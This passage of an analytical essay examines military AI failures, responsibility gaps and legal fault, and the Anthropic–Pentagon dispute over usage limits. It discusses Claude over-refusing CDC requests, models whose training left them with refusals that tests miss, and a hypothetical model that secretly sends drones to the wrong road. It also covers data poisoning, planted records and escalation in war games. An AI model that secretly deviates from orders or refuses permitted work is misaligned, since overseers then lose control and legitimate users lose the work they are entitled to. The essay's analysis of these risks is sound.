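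Information about sources was getting lost long before chatbots. In 2003 the United States told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, largely on the word of an informant who later admitted lying. AI makes the problem worse mainly by making polished reports easier to produce. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon promised in a January 2026 memo to give all three million of its soldiers and civilian staff access to leading AI models. If one in a thousand of them circulated one bad inference a year, that would be 3,000 a year, or about eight a day.

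### Delegation that nobody chose

In the earlier cases, somebody knowingly chose to use a machine. An officer using Maven can see that software has ranked the targets, and an Israeli commander who lowered a required score knew that software had produced the scores. The commander who ordered aircraft up to intercept the Chinese ship seems to have made no such choice. The analyst had the chatbot make the inference that largely settled the matter, and everyone further up relied on that inference without being told where it came from.

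Training officers to be wary of AI therefore does little good when they don't know that a claim came from AI. Participants in the experiments on automation bias knew when their advice came from a machine. In *Black Box Warfare*, that knowledge made Israeli military personnel more cautious. They trusted human officers more, and would have given the same trust to a chatbot's claim if it appeared in an analyst's format. Even an officer with ample time and full authority to refuse, two of the conditions for a real review, would not have known which question to ask.

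The label "produced with the help of AI" would soon appear on nearly every report and give readers very little information. The analyst used AI to interpret the cargo, which created the danger, and again to format the text, which mostly hid it. A useful label would be attached to the particular claim and state that a model had inferred it, from which records, and whether a person had checked it against them. An officer could then ask someone to read the manifest before any aircraft took off.

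### Should the analyst, the chatbot or the commander take the blame?

The analyst passed on a serious accusation without catching the error, and is the easiest person to blame. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that companies using AI hold whoever delivers a piece of work accountable for it. That is a good rule for analysts too, but it doesn't explain how one unchecked report got as far as a boarding party. CNN's sources also said, according to The Maritime Executive, that comparable errors had happened before, so another analyst may well make the same mistake. The Pentagon was meanwhile urging its staff to experiment with AI.

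The chatbot's error explains where the false claim came from. It was probably a *hallucination*, in which a model presents something false or invented as fact. But a chatbot cannot launch aircraft, and people who use one for intelligence work know, or should know, that it makes things up. It is also hard to say whether the error was misalignment. If the intercepted messages were misleading, the chatbot made a mistake in DeepMind's sense. If it had learned in training to give confident answers on weak evidence, DeepMind's broad definition might count the error as misalignment. Investigators would need the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer and the records behind it to determine which happened.

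Legal questions aside, the commander is responsible for the operation, and it was surely wrong to wait until planes were in the air to look more closely. A ship can be followed for days, so there was probably time to ask for the evidence. But a commander who demanded the raw data behind every report could not run a war, and this report looked normal. Blaming the commander also leaves out the people who let staff use chatbots for such work before deciding how to check the results.

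Those people may be the most important. Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence bodies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. A common standard could have stopped the claim before it left the analyst. It would not have made the analyst careful or the chatbot accurate, so explaining the case requires all four causes. Removing any one of them might have prevented the near miss.

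Nobody involved seems to have wanted to seize an innocent ship, so this was not misuse. But because the chatbot drew on public information, a third country that wanted to set the United States against China could plant false shipping records for such systems to find. That would be misuse, and the commander would see the same report.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations within days of CNN's story. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wanted inspectors general to examine this episode, the Minab school strike, and whether the military had concealed other serious failures. They argued for standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can achieve that, just as none can eliminate human errors. Requiring a second person to check any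 AI inference before it can set off an armed operation would be more modest and easier to enforce.

Shen Yi of Fudan University drew a similar lesson, telling the state-run Global Times that the advantages of AI create risks when speed comes before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Shen's point is sound, though Chinese state media have an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon.

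### When the decision is whether to fight

Most military AI policy concerns how to fight, for example which building to strike in a war that has already begun. Boarding a Chinese ship, by contrast, could have started a new conflict. Yee-Kuang Heng examines decisions about whether to use force, and asks how governments can guard against automation bias and *deskilling*, the loss of skills that people stop using. Heng proposes changing organisations as well as software, by teaching officials about AI, having people challenge the prevailing view, and strengthening institutions through audit trails and links to other agencies.

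Heng offers these as research proposals, not proven remedies. The ship case gives some support to the second and third. The officials who looked again were in effect challenging the report, and they succeeded because they could trace it back to the chatbot. Someone who had seen only the formatted text could have questioned whether a raid was wise, but not whether the cargo was real.

Deskilling would make such challenges harder. An analyst who has always had a chatbot read manifests may lack the experience to know that a suspicious-looking pump is standard equipment for a dairy. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" that helps them spot rare exceptions. It also reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and that researchers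 at Princeton found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. These findings don't show what happened at Special Operations Command, but they do suggest that an analyst who already suspects a ship is a poor judge of chatbot output that supports the suspicion.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, regards software that advises commanders as a neglected risk. In its memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have paid the risk little attention because they assume a system that only advises leaves human judgment intact. They say these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander choosing among three ranked options may never learn that the software discarded a fourth, such as following the ship to port and asking the local authorities to inspect it.

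The memo lists several ways AI output could mislead a commander. An enemy might corrupt a system's training data or feed it false sensor readings. A system might also understate likely civilian deaths because its users prefer to hear that a mission is feasible, or perform badly against an enemy whose tactics differ from those in its training. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments with advanced models, but the memo treats their effect on military operations as plausible rather than established.

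Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend its autonomous weapons directive to decision-support systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI had generated a target or recommended lethal force, and the systems would keep logs and a readable record of their reasoning. The logs would have been useful in the case of the ship. But a general chatbot on an analyst's computer might not count as a system for generating targets, so the rules might not cover it. It would be safer to apply them to any AI inference that leads to the use of force, whatever product it comes from.

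### What war games with language models can show

Some researchers test how language models behave in a crisis by simulating one. The models typically act as leaders of rival states and choose their moves turn by turn, from negotiation up to nuclear attack. Euronews (2026) reported that, in a preprint from King's College London, chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which advanced models had a pronounced bias towards escalation when time was short.

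The result about time pressure is the more informative of the two. If the same models escalate more when they face a deadline, the deadline is probably a cause, at least within the game. The frequent threats are harder to interpret, because governments make nuclear threats partly to avoid using the weapons, and threatening an attack is very different from launching one. Their significance also depends on how often people would make them in the same scenario. A model that nearly always threatened nuclear use would be behaving normally for that game if human players did so nine times out of ten, but its behaviour would be alarming if they did so only once in ten.

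A simulated crisis cannot show how likely a real one is. The designers choose the dispute, the available moves and the number of turns, and a scenario with few peaceful options will produce a lot of escalation. The models may treat the exercise as fiction, since their training data contains many novels and few real presidential deliberations, and nobody dies if they are wrong. Results from one set of models may not hold for their successors.

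The larger problem is that these games give the model the role of leader, which no government is known to have done. In the case of the ship, the chatbot gave false information about the cargo, and people escalated. It did not recommend an attack or make a threat. A model that was peaceful as a simulated president could have made the same error.

Researchers could test that danger more directly by giving teams of officers the same crisis and the same false report. Half the teams would be told that a chatbot had inferred the key claim, and the other half would see the report in a standard intelligence format that didn't mention the chatbot. If the second group ordered far more boardings, the difference would measure the effect of leaving out the source. Researchers could also count how many teams asked for the original manifest.

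### Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision. These are political statements that no inspectors verify.

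The American position has since become less certain. IANS reports that the senators criticised the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 order on AI. Rules issued alongside the memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of critical steps in a nuclear decision, so the revocation puts that ban in doubt. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported that an internal Pentagon memo suggested the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence. That doesn't show whether the AI was helping with maintenance schedules or with warnings of an attack.

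Other governments' official policies are not much clearer, so the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) had to draw on technical journals, press reports and industry sources when it surveyed the use of AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States. It looked for the points at which each state might be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control". A state could satisfy "human control" by having a president give the order, even if software had produced all the evidence the president saw.

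The word "informing" in the American pledge of 2022 is valuable. Suppose that the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that warning software raises a false alarm about once in 10,000 days. Even if the software never misses an attack, an alarm is about 100 times more likely to be false than real. A president who knows that the warning rests on one program's inference can wait for a second, independent sensor. If told only that "intelligence confirms a launch", the president would still make the decision but may see no reason to wait.

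## Who is responsible when a person and a machine share a decision?

Suppose the alarm is false and the president orders a nuclear attack in response. The president had no way of knowing that the "intelligence" was one program's inference. The engineers who wrote the program never chose to attack anyone, and punishing the program would be pointless. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a case where someone should answer for the harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. If such gaps are rare, somebody is probably to blame even for a bad strike that is neither misuse nor misalignment, but if they are common, such a strike may often be nobody's fault.

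### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Ordinarily, people who use a machine according to its manual accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't work as described. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Such machines learn partly by trial and error, so better engineering cannot remove all their mistakes.

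Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft's software registered the surrender and perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Together, the two papers support the following argument:

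1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Delegating a decision to a machine that learns or chooses for itself reduces the control and foresight of its programmers and of the commander who uses it.
3. For some harms, too little control and foresight remain for any person to deserve blame.
4. Nobody can justly blame the machine either.
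5. So some harms that would be crimes if a human had chosen them are nobody's fault.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law. Sparrow is stricter. He holds that fighting a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths in it, so armies should not use weapons that make this impossible.

### Blaming the machine

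Sparrow considers how an army might punish a robot, such as by destroying it or docking any wages it earned. He argues that this would count as punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. A robot like that would have moral claims of its own, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier. His argument seems right for today's targeting software. Developers who withdraw and retrain a faulty model are repairing it, and grieving relatives would not see that as punishment.

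Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but who are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison may weaken his argument. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in the fighting. The judges did not have to show that he controlled what each child did. His conviction shows that we can blame someone for sending an agent they can't fully control into battle, even though it did not make him guilty of every killing by a child.

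### How much control does blame require?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have it. By his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably happen after a certain order and would not happen without that order.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a region and attack lawful targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The commander controlled whether anyone faced that risk, because the drone would have stayed on the ground without the order, but not whether those particular soldiers died, since the drone might easily have found other targets or none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. Nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that he didn't control which captive died.

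Unlike the killer, the commander may not want anyone to die, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if the decision was careless or reckless. Similarly, a commander who deploys a weapon is *answerable* for the risk even if nobody should blame them for taking it.

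Himmelreich assumes that the commander had a real choice about deploying the weapon, and he sets aside what the commander knew. Both matter in the cases described earlier. The commander who sent aircraft to intercept the Chinese ship apparently didn't know that the key claim came from a chatbot, so he never decided to rely on one. An officer with thirty seconds to check each vehicle can do little more than click. Himmelreich's argument applies much better to the people who had earlier let analysts use chatbots without a check, and to the general who set the thirty-second limit.

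Those people also have the most foresight, because they see the error rates. Blame doesn't require them to forecast each error. A driver who speeds past a school every morning is to blame if he hits a child, even though he could not have predicted which one. Matthias thought statistics could not help here. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he wrote, does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But the general who knew that one in fifty of the vehicles was a civilian bus could be almost sure that some strike would hit one, even though he could not say which strike.

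Sparrow anticipates part of this reply. Commanders who fire long-range artillery accept that some shells will miss, and we hold them responsible for the deaths. He objects that it is strange to treat a "smart" weapon like a stray shell, and that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander. His objection is persuasive if a weapon passes every reasonable test and then does something nobody had grounds to expect, but much less so if the army knew how often the weapon went wrong.

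Sparrow also noticed that keeping a human in the loop might not close the gap. A fighter pilot may see only icons, which software has marked as friendly or hostile, and Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in almost this position. Their computer followed fixed rules, so the problem is not limited to machines that learn. Anyone with one source of information and a minute to act has little control or foresight.

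### Do the remaining gaps matter?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. He defines a gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. But autonomy does not excuse people who were careless or malicious. An engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to find out what could go wrong is to blame if it injures someone, even though she could not have predicted what it would do. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say what behaviour the machine's autonomy would excuse in that case.

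Königs also thinks responsibility gaps would do little damage. They would not encourage carelessness, because careless people would still be to blame. Sparrow's deeper worry is that we disrespect our enemies, treating them "like vermin", if nobody is responsible for killing them. Königs replies that a country can show respect in other ways, such as with monuments, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. He would accept the gap if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians.

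Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody can consistently accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them, because calling something a gap implies that something is missing. The dispute is partly about words, since Königs says he would deny that gaps exist if the definition made every gap a problem.

Königs seems right on the main point, because saving a family matters more than having someone to blame for its death. But his test depends on knowing what proper care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, raise this difficulty against a similar view, which compares AI failures to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Engineers largely agree on what precautions a bridge needs, but what counts as reasonable care with AI is in dispute.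 The main rules on military AI don't define an adequate review, so it is hard to prove that an officer's review was careless.

Königs also leaves out the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm. The omission is fair in a paper about autonomous machines, since the problem is much older than AI, but the problem is prominent in the recorded military failures. At Minab, five groups of people could have caught the error. Several of them may have fallen slightly short, but small faults spread across groups don't make any one person deserve the blame for about 157 deaths.

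### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The table gives a military example of each.

| Gap | What is missing | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Several teams overlook an old record, none of them by much |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | An officer approves a target because of its high score and can't say what produced the score |
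| Public accountability | Officials who explain decisions to the public | The Pentagon withholds its report on a school strike |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to perform it | Operators know the law but lack the training to resist pressure from superiors |

They add that these gaps can occur with machines that don't learn, and that large bureaucracies produced them before AI. But AI can make them worse. When a public body automates its decisions, for example, discretion passes from officials who meet citizens to programmers and contractors whose work the public rarely sees.

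The distinction helps because a remedy for one gap may not work for another. The evidence for a public accountability gap is strong, since the US military has said that it cannot tell which of its strikes used AI. It is much less clear that nobody deserves blame for those strikes. Better records would help with both gaps. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI can improve accountability, because human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while software can log the information a commander considered and the options they rejected. This is a good argument for requiring logs, but they won't help people outside the army if it deletes them or keeps them secret.

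Another proposal is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can do this for harm caused by AI simply by declaring it. A commander who signed such a declaration would at least give bereaved families someone to question. But it would be wrong to punish the commander because of the signature alone if the commander could not have prevented the deaths.

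### Moral crumple zones

Organisations often blame someone for a failure whether or not that person had much control over it. Elish (2019) calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except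 for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but objects that this account leaves out the designers who gave them misleading instruments and the managers who had put off repairs.

The 2018 Uber crash followed the same pattern. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, but prosecutors found the company not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. According to the police, she had been watching a television programme on her phone. A person in a crumple zone can therefore be partly at fault and still be blamed unfairly, because the blame is too large compared with what others did.

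An officer who approves strikes is clearly at risk of becoming a crumple zone. In the earlier example of the fifty errors, nobody had time to examine 700 of the 1,000 recommendations, but an officer's name would be on every approval. Officers could protect themselves by having the system record how much time and evidence they had for each approval. Commanders who insist that "a human always decides" should welcome this record, because it would show whether the officer had enough time and evidence to decide.

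Blame can also move the other way, from officials to software. When the British government cancelled exams during the pandemic in 2020, England's exams regulator used a formula to adjust teachers' predicted grades, partly according to each school's past results. Officials had designed and approved the formula, and it worked roughly as designed. But that August Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told schoolchildren that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their exam results.

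A general could say something similar about targeting software, perhaps after choosing it as cover for strikes he would not have ordered openly. The excuse is sometimes true, since software can have faults that its users could not have found. Investigators can test it by asking who set the required score, who saw the test results and who decided that the checks were sufficient. The same questions would help an officer blamed for other people's decisions. A commander who set an impossible pace benefits whether the blame falls on a careless officer or a rogue program, because both explanations leave out the pace he set.

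### How people assign and feel blame

Experiments give Elish's idea some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

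That result matters for targeting because a bad strike often requires two errors, one by the software and one by the reviewer who missed it. If the public reacts as it does to cars, it will blame the software too little, and therefore also the people who built and bought it. But the crashes were hypothetical, and people may judge soldiers differently from drivers.

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. Among participants willing to judge the machines, more than 80 per cent said the agent should strike, whichever agent it was. But they blamed humans and machines differently depending on whether the agent chose to strike. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command,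 whose orders can help justify a strike, and are less likely to see a machine that way.

Operators may feel less responsible when a machine advises them. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators deciding whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. Each cadet made some decisions alone, some with advice from an aggressive AI and some with advice from a cautious one. The advice influenced their decisions in the hard cases, and the cadets reported less responsibility with an AI's support than without it. An indirect measure of their *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing what one does, did not fall in the same way. So they may have felt in control of the act while taking less responsibility for its results. Because this was a simulation, it cannot show whether officers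 who feel less responsible check real targets less carefully. Commanders should still take the possibility seriously, because an officer's approval is useful only if the officer regards the decision as their own.

### The duty to check

The law sets its own conditions for fault, so lawyers don't have to settle the philosophical dispute. It also separates the lawfulness of an attack from individual guilt, so a strike can violate the law of war without anyone having committed a war crime.

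The most relevant duty is to take feasible precautions. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined this treaty, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

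"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A commander who has days to plan a strike on a warehouse can usually get a recent image, and approving the strike on a software score alone would probably breach the duty. A ship's captain who expects a missile within a minute can do much less. But commanders should not be able to excuse a lack of checks by pointing to a time limit they set themselves. The duty also covers planners, so the general who gave his officers thirty seconds per vehicle could hardly argue that they had no time to check.

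### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Convicting an individual requires proof of a state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch any attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. The accused must generally have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have read as requiring near certainty.

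A commander who honestly believes software that identifies a building as a weapons store does not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief is foolish. Relying on the software is therefore a strong defence to the most serious charge, but it fails if the commander knew the identification was false.

The case of the general with the night-time buses is harder to classify. Each strike had a 2 per cent chance of hitting a bus. If a bus carries 30 people and a hit kills them all, that is 0.6 expected civilian deaths per strike, which a court might not call clearly excessive for destroying a troop transport. Over 200 strikes, the expected toll is 120 deaths, but a prosecutor who had to assess each strike separately could miss that total.

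Recklessness would describe the general's fault well, but lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for a war crime. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. Judges at the International Criminal Court accepted a form of recklessness in 2007, but others rejected it in 2009, and later decisions have mostly followed the 2009 ruling.

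The case for including recklessness is especially strong with AI. If commanders are liable only when they were nearly certain of the harm, they are legally safer not knowing how often the software is wrong. But almost every attack near civilians involves some known risk, and commanders fear that courts will judge them with hindsight. Recklessness covers only unjustified risks, which partly addresses this fear, though someone still has to decide afterwards whether a risk was justified.

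The dispute affects the UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case for war crimes. Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the International Criminal Court when the war began, so a trial there is unlikely in any case.

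National law can punish lesser faults. US military law, for example, makes careless neglect of duty an offence. But armies often rely on discipline rather than prosecution. After the 2015 air strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

### Commanders and states

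*Command responsibility* makes superiors criminally liable for some crimes committed by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty of a crime committed by forces under his effective control if the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly, he knew or should have known about it, and he did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is a lower standard of knowledge than the law requires to convict the soldier who commits the crime.

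This can fill the responsibility gap only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the officer who approved the strike honestly believed the software, he committed no crime for which a superior could be liable, and the software cannot commit one. Oddly, a commander may go to prison for carelessly failing to notice that his soldiers are murdering civilians, but may not for carelessly failing to notice that his software keeps selecting civilians. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* reviews the legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might fill such gaps. A legislature could also create an offence of recklessly deploying a targeting system, which would directly cover the case of the general and his buses.

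Under the law of *state responsibility*, a state answers for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if they break the law of war, whether or not any individual is found guilty. This suits cases like Minab, where the fault may be spread across several offices, because an investigator can consider what the military as a whole knew and failed to check. But many lawyers hold that a state has broken no rule if its forces took all feasible precautions, so some mistakes would not be covered.

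Enforcement is also weak. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and no court ruled on who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

### Fault between intent and accident

The warehouse case shows how much depends on the commander's state of mind. The versions below differ only in what the commander knew or wanted. In each, the software ranks the building as its makers intended, using the same old record, and the same families die.

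| The commander's state of mind | Degree of fault | Likely legal result for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that families lived there and wanted to kill them | Intent | Guilty of a war crime |
| Knew that families lived there but wanted only to destroy weapons | Knowledge | Guilty of a war crime if the expected deaths were clearly excessive |
| Knew that many records were months old and ordered the strike without a check | Recklessness | Disputed as a war crime, but possibly an offence under national law |
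| Did not think about the age of the records, but should have | Negligence | Discipline or a lesser national offence |
| Made every feasible check and found nothing | None | None |

The software is not misaligned in any of these versions, and only the commander who wanted to kill the families misused it. But the commander who ignored the age of the records is also at fault, through recklessness or negligence. An inquiry that looked only for misuse and misalignment would wrongly clear that commander.

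Investigators need evidence of what each of these commanders knew to tell them apart. An army could provide some of it by displaying the age of every record beside the recommendation and logging that the commander had seen it. A careful commander who saw that a record was old would have a reason to check it, and a reckless one could no longer claim that he had not known its age.

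## Is an AI system that refuses an order misaligned?

Even if a system displays the age of a record, a reckless commander can still order the strike. A developer could instead build a system that declines some orders. Suppose a commander tells a language model to direct armed drones over a mountain road to attack enemy lorries without waiting for anyone's approval. The army's lawyers have cleared the plan, and US policy does not require a human in the loop. The model replies that it will track the lorries but won't direct attacks that no person has approved.

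The commander sees the refusal as disobedience, but the developer trained the model to decline such tasks and sees it as working as designed. The refusal may protect a farmer driving home along the road, but if the lorries are carrying rockets, it may also get some of the commander's soldiers killed.

### Misaligned with whom?

An AI system is aligned or misaligned only relative to someone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe alignment as a match between a system's goals and those of some group, which they call the *alignment target* and which may be the designers, the users, all of humanity or somebody else. The model over the mountain road is aligned with its developer but misaligned with the commander.

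| Behaviour | Whose wishes it matches | Whose wishes it goes against |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a lawful but disputed task, as its developer intended | The developer's | The commander's |
| Declines harmless requests because training made it too cautious | Nobody's | The user's and the developer's |
| Declines an order to shoot prisoners | The state's, if its laws express its wishes | The commander's |
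| Secretly favours one faction | The faction's | Everybody else's |

It can be hard to tell which row a refusal belongs in. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the agency was using the commercial version of the model instead of one tailored to government work. Caution that suits the general public may be wrong for scientists who study diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

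Even developers may not always know whether a refusal was part of the design. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, reports that Anthropic trains Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil good judgment, rather than hard-coding a list of rules. A developer that relies on a system's judgment should expect some refusals that nobody specified in advance.

An open refusal is also much less dangerous than a hidden one, because the commander knows about it and can have a person approve each attack or use another system. If the model had accepted the order and secretly sent the drones to the wrong road, it might have spared the same farmer, but the commander would have planned the night around an attack that would not happen.

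### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In the best-known dispute of this kind, a company rather than a model refused. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

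In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but insisted on keeping the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

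Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures later that month and noted that the government had never applied the label to an American company.

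Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled almost entirely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the law on supply-chain risks.

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April the court had declined to suspend the designation while the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

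On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases. For now, one designation is void and the other stands.

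### What each side had right

The Pentagon's best argument is that an army must be able to rely on its equipment during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters reported. An officer in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a company's permission, yet Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

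Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

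However, Katsas's worry does not depend on outside interference, because training alone can leave a model with refusals that tests miss. Suppose a model refuses one in 1,000 urgent requests. A test with 200 such requests has about an 82 per cent chance of finding no refusals (0.999<sup>200</sup>), but the model would refuse about ten of 10,000 such requests in a war. This is a good reason to test models much more thoroughly, but it applies to every supplier.

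Anthropic's best argument is that it knew where its own model was unreliable and was free not to sell it for those uses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin also doubted that the government feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. That threat is limited evidence that the fear was insincere, since an army can depend on an ammunition factory and still distrust its owner. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

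The two courts were also applying different laws. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law the appeals court had to interpret also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The government told the appeals court that its two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

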